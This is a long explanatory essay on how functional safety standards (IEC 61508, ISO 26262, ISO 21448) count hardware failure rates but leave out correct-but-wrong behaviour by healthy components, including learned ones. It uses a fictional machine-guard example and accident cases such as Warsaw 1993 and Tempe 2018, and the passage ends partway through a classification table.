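# Why functional safety calculations assume that a healthy component behaves correctly, and how learning systems break that assumption

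## What does a functional safety calculation count?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with equipment that must work properly to keep people from getting hurt, such as the light curtain that stops a press when an arm reaches in, the valve that closes when a boiler overheats, or the electronics behind a car's brakes. Engineers have to show in advance that this equipment will seldom fail. As part of this, they estimate how often it will fail in a dangerous way by adding up the chances that individual parts will break.

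A part that has not broken adds nothing to that sum, so the calculation in effect assumes that the part behaves correctly. This assumption is trivial for a relay but serious for a learned component, whose behaviour is fitted to data instead of written out. A learned component can produce a dangerous output while every transistor in it works as built. How serious the assumption is depends on what exactly the sum includes.

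Two families of standards govern most of this work. IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any industry. ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization, adapts it to road vehicles. The two use similar but not identical vocabularies.

### Faults, errors and failures

The vocabulary part of IEC 61508, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm covers injury, damage to health, and damage to property or the environment. A press with a moving ram is a hazard whether or not anyone is standing near it. A safety function is a job that a system does to achieve or maintain a safe state of the equipment "in respect of a specific hazardous event". ISO/IEC's *Artificial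 intelligence* (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, repeats this wording from IEC 61508. "Stop the ram when a hand crosses this line" is specific enough to be a safety function, unlike "be safe". Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on the "correct functioning" of the systems that carry out such jobs. Correct functioning includes more than the absence of breakage.

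Functional safety distinguishes between fault, error and failure, which are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary part of ISO 26262, defines a fault as an "abnormal condition that can cause an element or an item to fail". An error is a discrepancy between the value a system has computed, observed or measured and the true, specified or theoretically correct value. A failure is the end of an intended behaviour as the result of a fault. For example, a cracked solder joint in a camera is a fault. If the crack turns half the picture black although the scene is bright, the incorrect picture is an error. A failure occurs if the machine that the camera guards then does not stop when it should.

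ISO narrowed the definition of failure in 2018. In the 2011 edition, a failure was the loss of an element's ability to perform a function as required, and a note listed incorrect specification as one source. The engineering software company Ansys still uses the main part of that wording in its glossary, *ISO 26262 Definitions*. The current definition requires a failure to result from a fault, but ISO allows an error to arise from either a fault or unforeseen operating conditions. If unforeseen conditions cause an error in equipment without a fault, that error does not obviously lead to a failure as ISO now defines it. Engineers now use a separate term, functional insufficiency, for the shortcoming behind such an error.

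The standards also sort failures by cause. A random hardware failure, in the ISO 26262 wording that Ansys reproduces, "may occur unpredictably during the lifetime of a hardware element" and follows a probability distribution. Microchip's glossary, *Abbreviations and Definitions*, traces such failures to physical degradation mechanisms in the part. No one can predict when a particular capacitor will fail, but the failure rate across many capacitors is fairly predictable. IADC's *Random Failure*, an entry in a drilling-industry lexicon, gives this as the reason that probabilistic calculation is possible.

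The IEC describes a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which can be removed only by changing the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation. A typical cause is a timing constant with a misplaced decimal point. Every unit produced has the error, and the same circumstances will trigger the failure every time. Microchip points out that adding a spare unit doesn't help, because both copies misbehave in the same way.

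According to ISO/IEC, random failures were the main worry when safety functions were implemented entirely in hardware, and attention moved to systematic failures as software spread. The calculations still leave out systematic failures because, according to IEC, their probability "cannot in general be quantified". The standards control them through the rigour of the development process instead. A speaker on the podcast of Kenexis, a safety consultancy, says that the calculations engineers do to verify a safety system cover the probability of failure "due to random hardware faults".

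Those calculations do not cover a component that is healthy, meaning that its hardware has no fault and it runs exactly as built and programmed. The unit with the misplaced decimal point is healthy in this sense.

### The failure rate

ISO defines the failure rate, written λ, for hardware elements only. It is the probability density of failure divided by the probability of survival:

λ(t) = f(t) / R(t)

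Here f(t) is the density of failures at time t and R(t) is the chance that a unit is still working then. Put less formally, λ is the fraction of surviving units that fail per hour. A note to the definition adds that the rate "is assumed to be constant". With a constant λ the survival probability has to be an exponential:

R(t) = e^(−λt), so the chance of failure by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), or about λt while λt is small.

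Under the exponential model, a ten-year-old part that still works is exactly as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. Real parts do not behave like that over their whole lives. Manufacturing defects cause some to fail early and wear causes the rest to fail late, so the model's constant failure rate describes only the long period in between. Manufacturers try to keep equipment within that period by running new parts for a while before sale and by setting a replacement date.

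Because the rates are tiny, engineers count in FIT ("failures in time"). One FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation, so a processor rated at 1,000 FIT has λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its chance of failing is a little under 0.9% within a year (8,760 hours) and about 8.4% within ten years. The reciprocal of λ is a million hours, or 114 years, but the processor would wear out well before then.

Constant failure rates can also be added together. Suppose a function needs all three of its parts to work, and the parts fail independently. The chance that all three survive to time t is the product of three exponentials, e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t), so the failure rate of the whole is the sum of the rates of the parts. This accounts for most of the method's practical appeal, because an engineer can take rates from field returns, life tests or published handbooks and add them up for a device that nobody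 has built yet.

### Which failures matter

A safe failure leads to "spurious operation of the safety function," in the words of IEC 61508 as quoted in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*. For example, the press stops for no reason, which hurts production but puts nobody at risk. A dangerous failure leaves the safety function unable to act when someone needs it.

Equipment also tests itself. A processor can check its memory against stored checksums, and a camera can send a known test pattern. Any failure is therefore detected or undetected as well as safe or dangerous, which splits the total rate four ways:

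λ = λ_SD + λ_SU + λ_DD + λ_DU

with S for safe, D for dangerous in the first place, and D or U in the second for detected or undetected. If a test finds a dangerous failure and the system shuts the machine down before anyone can come to harm, the failure has become an inconvenience. The test has to run often enough for that, and the shutdown has to be quick enough. What remains is λ_DU, the dangerous failures that nothing reveals.

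Diagnostic coverage measures how much the tests achieve. For dangerous failures it is

DC = λ_DD / (λ_DD + λ_DU)

Diagnostic coverage of 90% means that the tests catch hardware failures that make up 90% of the dangerous failure rate. ISO's definition explicitly makes coverage a share of a failure rate, not a share of wrong outputs, so even a memory test with very high coverage checks only the memory.

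### From rates to integrity levels

IEC 61508 grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. A risk assessment determines the level a function needs, and each level has a numerical target for dangerous failure. The target takes one of two forms, depending on how often the function has to act.

If a safety function has to act more than once a year, or continuously, the measure is PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failure per hour. For a single channel (one chain from sensor to switch with no backup) whose self-tests shut the machine down in time, PFH equals λ_DU.

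If it has to act once a year or less, as an emergency shutdown valve might, the measure is PFD, the average probability of dangerous failure on demand. Here the interval between full inspections enters. Suppose a technician tests a single channel thoroughly every T hours and repairs whatever is wrong. A dangerous failure that the self-tests miss stays hidden until the next visit. At time t after a visit the chance that the channel is already dead is about λt, where λ now stands for λ_DU. That chance climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, so its average is half the final value:

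PFD ≈ (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ λt dt = λT/2

The approximation is accurate only when λT is small, and it leaves out the hours the channel spends under repair, which are usually few. Halving the inspection interval halves the PFD with no change to the equipment.

| SIL | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH (per hour) | The same PFH in FIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1,000 to 10,000 |
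| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 100 to 1,000 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 to 100 |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 to 10 |

The table stops at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because, according to IEC, those were the best figures a single, relatively complex system could achieve when the standard came out in 2010. That edition is still current. Voting on the hardware part of the third edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC's project record, and *Standards Development*, a page from the industry group The 61508 Association, lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. The draft of the general requirements, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still has a table of targets for each mode of demand, so the method should carry over.

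To reach the level, a design must meet the number and also have enough redundancy or self-testing for its complexity. Its developers must also have worked with the rigour the level requires.

Cars have their own scale, the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with D the most stringent. Engineers assign it by judging how severe the injury would be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could cope. The hardware volume of ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018) calls for an evaluation of the "Probabilistic Metric for random Hardware Failures", which is closely related to PFH. The usual target for ASIL D is below 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 10 FIT. For ASIL D, at least 99% of the failure rate of the safety-related hardware also has to come from faults that don't defeat a safety goal on their own, and there is a separate 90% target for faults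 that stay hidden until another fault occurs.

### A worked example: the machine guard

The following case is fictional, including all its numbers. A camera watches the floor around an industrial machine. A processor examines each picture, and an output stage cuts the power when a picture shows a person. The safety function is to stop the machine when a person enters. People walk in several times a day, so PFH is the right measure.

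The engineers carry out a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA), a long spreadsheet with a row for each way that each part can fail. For example, a relay in the output stage might have a failure rate of 100 FIT. The engineers first divide that rate among the ways the relay can fail, with 60 FIT for contacts that weld shut and 40 FIT for a coil that breaks. Then they work out how each failure affects the safety function. A broken coil releases the contacts and stops the machine, so those 40 FIT are safe. Welded contacts keep the power on whatever the processor commands, so those 60 FIT are dangerous. Finally, they look for a test that would detect the dangerous failures. A circuit that reads back the position of the contacts catches an estimated 90% of the welds, leaving 6 FIT dangerous and undetected. The engineers repeat this for every part and add up the columns.

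For the whole guard the totals come out as follows, with 90% coverage everywhere to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Part | Dangerous (FIT) | Detected (FIT) | Undetected (FIT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 800 | 720 | 80 |
| Processor | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Output stage | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Total | 2,000 | 1,800 | 200 |

Another 2,000 FIT are safe failures, which cause some stoppages at the factory but do not count toward the PFH. The PFH is 200 FIT, or 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous undetected failures per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band.

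At that rate, a single guard fails this way once in five million hours, or about 570 years, and a thousand guards running around the clock have between one and two such failures a year. A failure leads to an injury only if somebody walks in while the guard is not working.

This result depends heavily on coverage. With no self-tests, the figure would be 2,000 FIT, in the SIL 1 band. With 99% coverage it would be 20 FIT, which is in the SIL 3 band but still above the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows for a car. Improving the tests is often a cheaper way to lower the figure than improving the parts, and the estimate of what the tests catch deserves at least as much scrutiny as the failure rates.

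Safe failures do count toward the safe failure fraction, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected, which IEC 61508 uses to limit the SIL that can be claimed for a design. For this guard, the fraction is (2,000 + 1,800) / 4,000, or 95%. For complex electronics in a single channel, a fraction between 90% and 99% allows SIL 2 at most, the same level that the PFH gives. The two checks can also give different levels. If the same guard were installed in a vault that people enter less than once a year, and fully inspected annually, its PFD would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 / 2, or about 9 × 10⁻⁴. That is in the SIL 3 range, but the 95% safe failure fraction would still limit the claim to SIL 2.

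Suppose a person walks up to the machine and nothing is broken. The camera delivers a clear picture, the processor executes every instruction correctly, and the relay can open. But the software mistakes the person for a stack of boxes, so the machine keeps running. The spreadsheet has no row for this. The 800 FIT are for cameras that break, the 1,000 are for processors that break, and the 90% is the share of those faults that the tests would reveal. ISO states the same limit in the scope of the hardware part of ISO 26262, which "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well working electrical and electronic equipment does its job. The guard's figure would be 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour whether its software recognised everyone who walked in or nobody.

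## Why do these calculations take a working component to be a correct one?

The assumption that a working component is a correct one comes from ordinary steps in the analysis, not from an explicit rule. The first step is defining a failure. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Typology of failure rates* reports that, under IEC 61508, a unit fails when it can no longer perform "a required function". So someone has to decide what the unit is required to do before anyone can say that it has failed.

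IEC 61508 requires engineers to decide early what a safety system should do. *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) describes a life cycle of sixteen stages. Engineers look for the ways the equipment could go dangerously wrong in stage 3, write safety requirements to address them in stage 4, and assign each requirement to the relevant parts in stage 5. Detailed design comes later. Real projects go back and revise, as Ladkin notes, but the order affects the calculation. When engineers calculate the failure rate of the machine guard, they treat what the guard should do as settled and estimate only how often it will stop doing it.

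### How the assumption enters the sum

The rows of the spreadsheet are failure modes, which for electronic parts typically include an open circuit, a short circuit, an output stuck at one value and a reading that drifts. All are physical departures from the design, because the spreadsheet covers only random hardware failures. In *Systematic and random error in systems*, Ladkin (2018) warns that "random" here "means that your kit breaks" and does not have its statistical meaning.

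Texas Instruments' *Random and Systematic Faults* (2023) lists factors that affect how often such faults occur, including operating temperature, hours under power, voltage and neutron flux (stray neutrons can flip bits in a chip). The 1,000 FIT for the guard's processor should therefore go up if the factory gets hotter, but it won't change if the workers start wearing overalls the colour of the stacked boxes, even though that may make the guard much more dangerous.

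The table of component failures has a row for a damaged transistor that holds the guard's output at "nobody there", but none for software that misjudges a picture and sends the same signal.

To call a failure dangerous, an analyst has to know what the output should have been. This is easy for a relay, whose contacts should open when the processor commands it. Detecting the failure automatically requires something to compare the output with, such as a stored checksum. The guard's read-back circuit compares the position of the contacts with the processor's command. If the processor has misclassified a person as boxes and commands the machine to keep running, the contacts match the command and the test passes. A test that caught this error would need an independent source of information about whether somebody is standing there, but the guard has only one camera and one program.

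Engineers often combine the rows in a fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a dangerous event to its possible causes. An OR gate means that any one of the causes below it is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to occur together. For the guard, the top event is "machine runs with a person inside". An OR gate connects this event to an undetected camera failure, an undetected processor failure and an undetected weld in the relay. The tree has no branch for a working part that behaves incorrectly, so the calculation in effect gives that cause a probability of zero. An analyst could easily add the branch, but it is hard to find a probability for it.

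Even the branches that a fault tree includes can give an incomplete picture. A report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission records long-standing concerns about whether static fault trees properly capture how a digital control system and the plant around it interact over time.

### Design errors get a procedure instead of a number

IEC 61508 has only two classes of failure, random hardware failures and systematic failures. If the guard's failure to recognise a person counts as a failure at all, it is systematic, so the calculation leaves it out.

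exida's *Random versus Systematic Failures*, an article from a safety consultancy, traces the omission to discussions in the standards committee. The members reasoned that a systematic failure comes from a problem in a design or a procedure, that a change would fix the problem permanently, and that a failure which cannot happen again should not be counted. They assumed that the fix would always be completely effective.

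IEC's own reason is that nobody can in general quantify such failures. This does not fit well with the committee's reasoning, which implies that the rate is zero after the fix rather than unknown. Leaving the term out of the sum treats an unknown rate as zero, which is hard to justify for defects that nobody has found yet.

The standards instead require rigorous development. IEC 61508 has a scale of "systematic capability", which grades how much confidence a component's development deserves. Texas Instruments explains that these ratings have no FIT rate attached and represent levels of procedure that developers must follow. To meet them, the company wrote an internal development standard for its chips and had an outside assessor certify it. It says the scale rests on the idea that tight control of development could in theory reduce systematic faults to zero, while engineers can only manage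 random faults.

ISO 26262 works in a similar way for cars. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021), a white paper by a mostly French group of industrial and academic specialists, summarises what the standard requires of software developers. They must manage requirements strictly, break them down level by level, trace each one to the level below, test the implementation at several levels and keep every item under version control. A higher ASIL requires more stringent methods.

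The separation is most explicit in aviation. In its software guideline DO-178C, the American body RTCA warns that developing software to a given level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software" (quoted in Daniels and Tudor, 2022, *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*). Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains that safety assessors first judge how bad the effects would be if an aircraft function failed. From that severity they derive a numerical objective, which in conventional systems they have applied only to hardware, and a development assurance level, from E up to A, which sets the rigour of the design work. According to Pai, the guidelines intentionally avoid failure probabilities for software.

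| Framework | Broken hardware | Design errors |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | PFH or PFD target for the SIL | Systematic capability |
| ISO 26262 | Failure-rate target, usually below 10 FIT for ASIL D | Development methods graded by ASIL |
| Civil aviation | Probability per flight hour, around 10⁻⁹ or less for catastrophic failures | Development assurance level, E to A |

For development errors, EASA, the European aviation regulator, describes the step from the middle column to the right-hand one as translating an objective such as "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. This doesn't mean anyone has measured level A software failing less than once in a billion hours.

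IEC 61508 is less consistent on this point than its vocabulary suggests. Daniels and Tudor point out that its software part recommends probabilistic testing, and that an annex to another part lists how much failure-free operation would qualify existing software for each SIL. The annex is informative, so developers do not have to follow it.

### When the arrangement is reasonable

Handling design errors with a procedure, without putting a number on them, makes sense if the procedure can find the errors. For that, reviewers need a specification complete enough to check the design against. For example, they can test whether a circuit meets the requirement "Cut the power within 20 milliseconds of the beam breaking". The US Federal Aviation Administration has tried to reduce certification to three properties, which Delseny and colleagues list as intent, correctness and innocuity. Intent means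 that the defined functions are correct and complete with respect to the behaviour people want. Correctness means that the implementation matches the defined functions under foreseeable conditions. Innocuity means that anything in the implementation beyond those functions does no unacceptable harm. Correctness and innocuity are both judged against the defined functions, so a gap in the definition weakens them as well as intent.

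Behaviour also has to be repeatable. If a program gives the same output whenever it gets the same input in the same state, a test it passed yesterday still counts today, and an engineer who has reproduced a failure can confirm the repair. Ordinary software meets this condition in principle, but Littlewood (2000) observes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that failures can be hard to reproduce in practice because they depend on what other programs on the same computer are doing.

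Traceability matters because testing can only sample the inputs. An engineer who can trace requirements to the code that implements them, and back, can also look for unimplemented requirements and for code that serves no requirement. Such tracing is possible because instructions determine what a classical program does, whereas in machine learning, as Delseny and colleagues put it, the data essentially determine the behaviour.

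Finally, the design has to stay fixed. Reviews and tests are evidence about one version, so after any change, engineers have to decide which ones to repeat. The committee's idea of a permanent fix also depends on this, because a later change can bring an old fault back.

A frozen model, whose parameters no longer change, can satisfy the conditions of repeatability and fixed design. Pai points out that when a trained model has stopped learning, an input that produces a wrong answer once will produce it every time. But such a model usually lacks a complete specification and code that reviewers can trace to that specification. An adaptive controller, which changes its parameters in service, also lacks a fixed design.

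Good process leaves some defects even in classical software. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) put good practice at the time at less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. One of the best results he knew of, a smart-card project, had 0.04 defects per thousand lines, which would still mean four defects in 100,000 lines. He added that nobody had shown a reliable correlation between following a development-process model and the quality of the product. These figures are two decades old and tools have improved since, but they make it hard to read the zero in the calculation as an estimate rather than a convention.

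### Does software have a failure probability?

Engineers have argued for decades about whether they can determine how often any remaining defects will cause a failure. *Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (National Research Council, 1997) recorded a controversy over whether anyone can accurately assess software's probability of failure. *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants* (Liu, Ma and Lane, July 2026) still found the reliability of digital controls difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and analysts classify failure modes inconsistently.

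*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center, explains why software errors can look random when they are not. Software does not wear out. Its faults are there from the start, and it is "either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification". Each input gets a right or a wrong answer, but the inputs arrive in an unpredictable order, so the errors seem random from outside.

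The mathematics leads back to the hardware formula. Suppose a program handles K inputs per hour and gets each one wrong with the same small probability p, whatever happened before. The chance that it gets n inputs right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and in t hours it handles n = Kt of them. The chance of at least one failure by time t is therefore

P(t) = 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt) ≈ 1 − e^(−Kpt)

This is the exponential model used for parts that break, with λ = Kp. A hypothetical controller that handles ten readings a second (K = 36,000 per hour) and gets one in a billion dangerously wrong (p = 10⁻⁹) has λ = 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is one dangerous failure in a little over three years, which is too frequent even for SIL 1.

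The formula is the same for a relay and a program, but λ means something different. For a relay, it describes how the part degrades. For a program, it depends on p, the total probability of the inputs on which the program is wrong, and so on the surroundings as much as on the code. The same code has ten times the failure rate in a place where those inputs are ten times as common. Butler and Finelli, who derived the formula, argued that for life-critical systems, with targets below 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, testing long enough to establish the rate is impractical.

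Littlewood accepts that limit but thinks the word "systematic" has misled people. It describes how a fault shows itself, with the same circumstances producing the same failure. But the people near the machine care about when the next failure will come, and that is as uncertain for a design fault as for a worn part, because nobody knows when the triggering input will next occur. Probability is the natural way to express this uncertainty. Littlewood stresses that any such figure applies to a product in a particular environment.

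He also has data suggesting that design faults differ enormously in how often they appear. In a large set of problem reports on IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running. The most troublesome class appeared about every 19 months and made up around 1% of the faults or less. Counting defects would miss this difference, which matters a great deal for safety.

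Daniels and Tudor reject the approach for most software because it assumes that p stays the same on every run. They imagine a program that works perfectly for 65,535 runs and is then certain to fail because a counter overflows. A tester who stopped just before the failure would have been very confident in the program, and wrong. Another program cannot handle 29 February. Someone who started it on 1 March 2016 would have seen 35,040 hours without a failure by the end of 28 February 2020, and a failure the next day.

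Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, replied that these examples break the rules of the method. (A Bernoulli process is a series of independent trials with the same chance of success, like tosses of one coin.) The analyst first has to define a trial, including its starting state. Ladkin's example is a simplified nuclear reactor shutdown device that monitors one input line and should issue a shutdown command if the line stays high for a set time. After each command, the operators reset its entire memory to zero, so no counter can carry over to the next trial. Littlewood and Strigini (2022), in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, add that real demands on such a system may come a year apart, which makes independence plausible. They call leaving leap days out of a test a textbook sampling mistake.

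The defenders make the stronger case, but they insist on restrictive conditions. The method is easiest to defend for a simple device that starts afresh each time and operates in a well-understood environment. The protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was such a case. It was allowed to fail no more than once in a thousand demands, and engineers eventually used statistical testing to show with high confidence that it met this target. Littlewood and Strigini agree with Daniels and Tudor that such testing cannot show that a system meets the far stricter aviation targets before it enters service.

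*The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), written at the UK defence laboratory Dstl, gives a more practical argument for quantifying. Consider a fault tree with three components, in which the system fails if C fails or if A and B both fail. A is software, while B and C are physical parts with failure probabilities of 10⁻² and 10⁻⁵. Analysts often give the software an implausibly small figure such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the chance of A and B both failing negligible, so C accounts for almost all the risk. Suppose instead that the evidence supports only 10⁻² for the software. If A and B fail independently, the chance that both fail is 10⁻² × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁴, ten times the figure for C. Halving C's figure would lower the total from 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ to only 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, while halving B's would lower it to 6 × 10⁻⁵. An engineer who relied on the 10⁻³¹ figure would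 therefore spend the budget on improving C, when improving B would reduce the risk more.

Ashmore defends quantifying software only where testers can get a figure, and he wants that figure to be accurate to within a factor of ten or so. Some programs are small enough to test on every possible input. One that takes three 8-bit integers and three on-off flags has 2²⁷ possible inputs, about 134 million, and Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could run them all within a day. The tests need an "oracle", an independent way to tell whether each answer is right, and Ashmore used a formal specification for this. Quantifying software therefore has the same requirement as diagnostic coverage, which is that somebody must already know the right output. Ashmore says that his method does not cover requirements that are themselves wrong.

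The strongest objection to software failure rates, that they can hide the design causes of accidents, is based on that exclusion. According to Daniels and Tudor, no aircraft has been lost in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B or its successor failed to implement its requirements correctly. With some 27,000 commercial jets flying, they count this as evidence that rigorous development processes work. Littlewood and Strigini answer that a safety record is itself a statistical argument, and that it would need proper analysis before anyone could use it to conclude that the next aircraft is safe.

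Daniels and Tudor also describe accidents in which the software did what its requirements said. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw. A requirement allowed the ground spoilers and thrust reversers to deploy only when both main landing gear legs registered the aircraft's weight, and the resulting delay contributed to the accident. In 2007 another A320 overran the runway at São Paulo. The pilot had pulled only one thrust lever into reverse, and a requirement kept either reverser from deploying unless both levers were at idle or in reverse. Tests of this software against its requirements would have counted its behaviour on both landings as correct, so a failure rate from those tests, however low, would not have shown that the requirements needed changing.

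## How can equipment cause harm when nothing in it has failed?

When cars began to brake and steer based on sensor data, carmakers found that the cars could behave dangerously with nothing broken, as the machine guard and the two A320s had. They wrote a standard for this problem, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

ISO (2022) defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from functional insufficiencies, which can lie in the specification or in performance. A specification insufficiency is a gap or mistake in the description of what the system should do. ISO's examples are a cruise control that follows the car in front too closely because its rule for following distance is incomplete, and a car that meets an unusual road sign missing from its specification. A performance insufficiency is a limit on what the technology can do, such as the range of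 a sensor or the speed of a processor.

An insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition activates it. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign on a motorway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is whatever about that sign, in that place, led to the mistake. The same car might pass thousands of other signs without incident.

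In the machine guard example, the triggering condition is a worker walking in wearing overalls the same colour as the stacked boxes. This activates a weakness in the recognition program, which outputs "nobody there", an error ISO calls an output insufficiency. The machine keeps running, which is the hazardous behaviour. Harm follows only if the worker also comes within reach of the moving parts before anyone presses the emergency stop.

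People can contribute to this chain of events in two ways. A driver who switches on a motorway function in a town may cause the hazardous behaviour, which ISO calls direct misuse. A driver who falls asleep when they should be supervising the car can't correct hazardous behaviour that something else has caused, which is indirect misuse. ISO expects designers to allow for both if they are reasonably foreseeable.

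ISO 21448 also divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether anyone knows about them. For the guard, the four areas might look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker in dark clothes walks in, and tests have shown that the guard stops the machine | Tests have shown that the guard misses people in box-coloured overalls |
| Unknown | Nobody has tried a worker carrying a ladder, and the guard would cope | Nobody has tried a worker crouching behind a trolley, and the guard would miss him |

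Developers deal with the known hazardous scenarios by improving the function or restricting its use. Then they have to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An analyst can tell when a failure spreadsheet covers every part of the guard because the list of parts is finite, but developers have no such list of what might happen in front of a camera.

### A second standard beside ISO 26262

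ISO explains that a separate standard is needed because the ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. That assumption was tolerable for an airbag because engineers had decades of experience in deciding when one should inflate. A car that brakes for pedestrians has to determine from sensor data whether a pedestrian is there, and it can get this wrong even when no part has failed. ISO lists causes such as an inability to perceive the surroundings correctly and a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input, and adds that these factors are particularly relevant to machine learning.

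ISO 26262 defines a hazard in terms of "malfunctioning" behaviour. ISO 21448 keeps the definition but replaces that word with "hazardous". Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, had already urged a broader definition because they were concerned about harm from the way drivers and automation affect each other. A driver who thinks the car is smarter than it is may stop watching the road and gradually lose the skill to step in, even though nothing has malfunctioned.

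ISO put this work in a separate standard, ISO 21448, because it is different in kind from the work in ISO 26262. ISO 26262 relies mainly on traceable requirements and hardware targets, whereas ISO 21448 relies more on searching for scenarios, long-term driving and simulation, and monitoring cars after they go on sale. ISO published a first version in 2019 as a publicly available specification, which is less formal than a full standard. The full standard followed in 2022, widening the scope to all levels of driving automation and adding a clause on the period after customers start using a function.

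The two standards cover hazards with different causes. ISO 26262 applies when a camera breaks, and ISO 21448 applies when low sun dazzles a working camera. ISO 21448, the newer standard, excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It is also not intended for functions such as airbags and stability control, which already have well-trusted methods of testing.

### Warsaw, 1993

The problem is much older than learned components. On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm. It descended through 50 feet about 20 knots faster than recommended for its weight. The right main landing gear touched down 770 metres past the start of the runway, and the left gear followed nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres.

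The two-leg requirement kept the ground spoilers and thrust reversers locked for nine seconds, until the left wheels touched down. In that time the aircraft travelled 755 metres, more than a quarter of the 2,800-metre runway. It had about 1,275 metres left, and its ground speed was still 154 knots (285 km/h). It overran the runway and went over an earth bank, and two people died.

ISO 21448 applies only to road vehicles, but its terms also describe this case. The insufficiency was in the specification, which defined "on the ground" as "both legs compressed". The triggering condition was a fast landing on one leg with a strong tail wind. The rule was reasonable because a reverser that opens in flight can bring an aircraft down. A looser rule would have reduced the danger on landing but increased the danger in flight.

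It is harder to settle how much the logic contributed. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, complained that much of the internet discussion of aircraft accidents was qualitative, which makes it impossible to judge whether a supposed software effect matters. The figures for this accident suggest that the logic did matter, but they also show that the aircraft touched down late and fast before the logic had any influence. The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first and treated the aircraft's design as a further influence.

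The flight crew manual's description of the braking systems also had ambiguities and missing cases. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin translated the description into a formal notation, which helped him find them.

A failure-rate calculation for the spoilers and reversers would have covered jammed actuators, leaking hydraulic lines and failed sensors in the landing gear. None of these caused the nine-second delay. The accident would not have changed the calculated figure, which would still have correctly described how often the parts fail.

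In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. One of her examples is a chemical reactor controlled by a computer. The programmers had been told that if anything went wrong in the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. One day, the computer had just added catalyst to the reactor and was starting to increase the flow of cooling water when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the cooling water nearly off. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. The computer and the valves had all worked as specified, but their combined behavior was dangerous.

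The machine guard can illustrate the other half of her claim, that unreliable equipment isn't necessarily unsafe. A relay whose coil breaks every month is unreliable, but each break stops the machine, so nobody gets hurt. The failure-rate calculation is still useful, because welded contacts on the same relay can kill someone. But her argument means that a good figure for every part doesn't show whether the parts are doing the right thing together.

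### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber was using to test its automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct how the system had classified her and where it had predicted she would go.

| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
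|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (lidar, a laser scanner) | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Not moving and along the neighbouring lane by turns |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's path |
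| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

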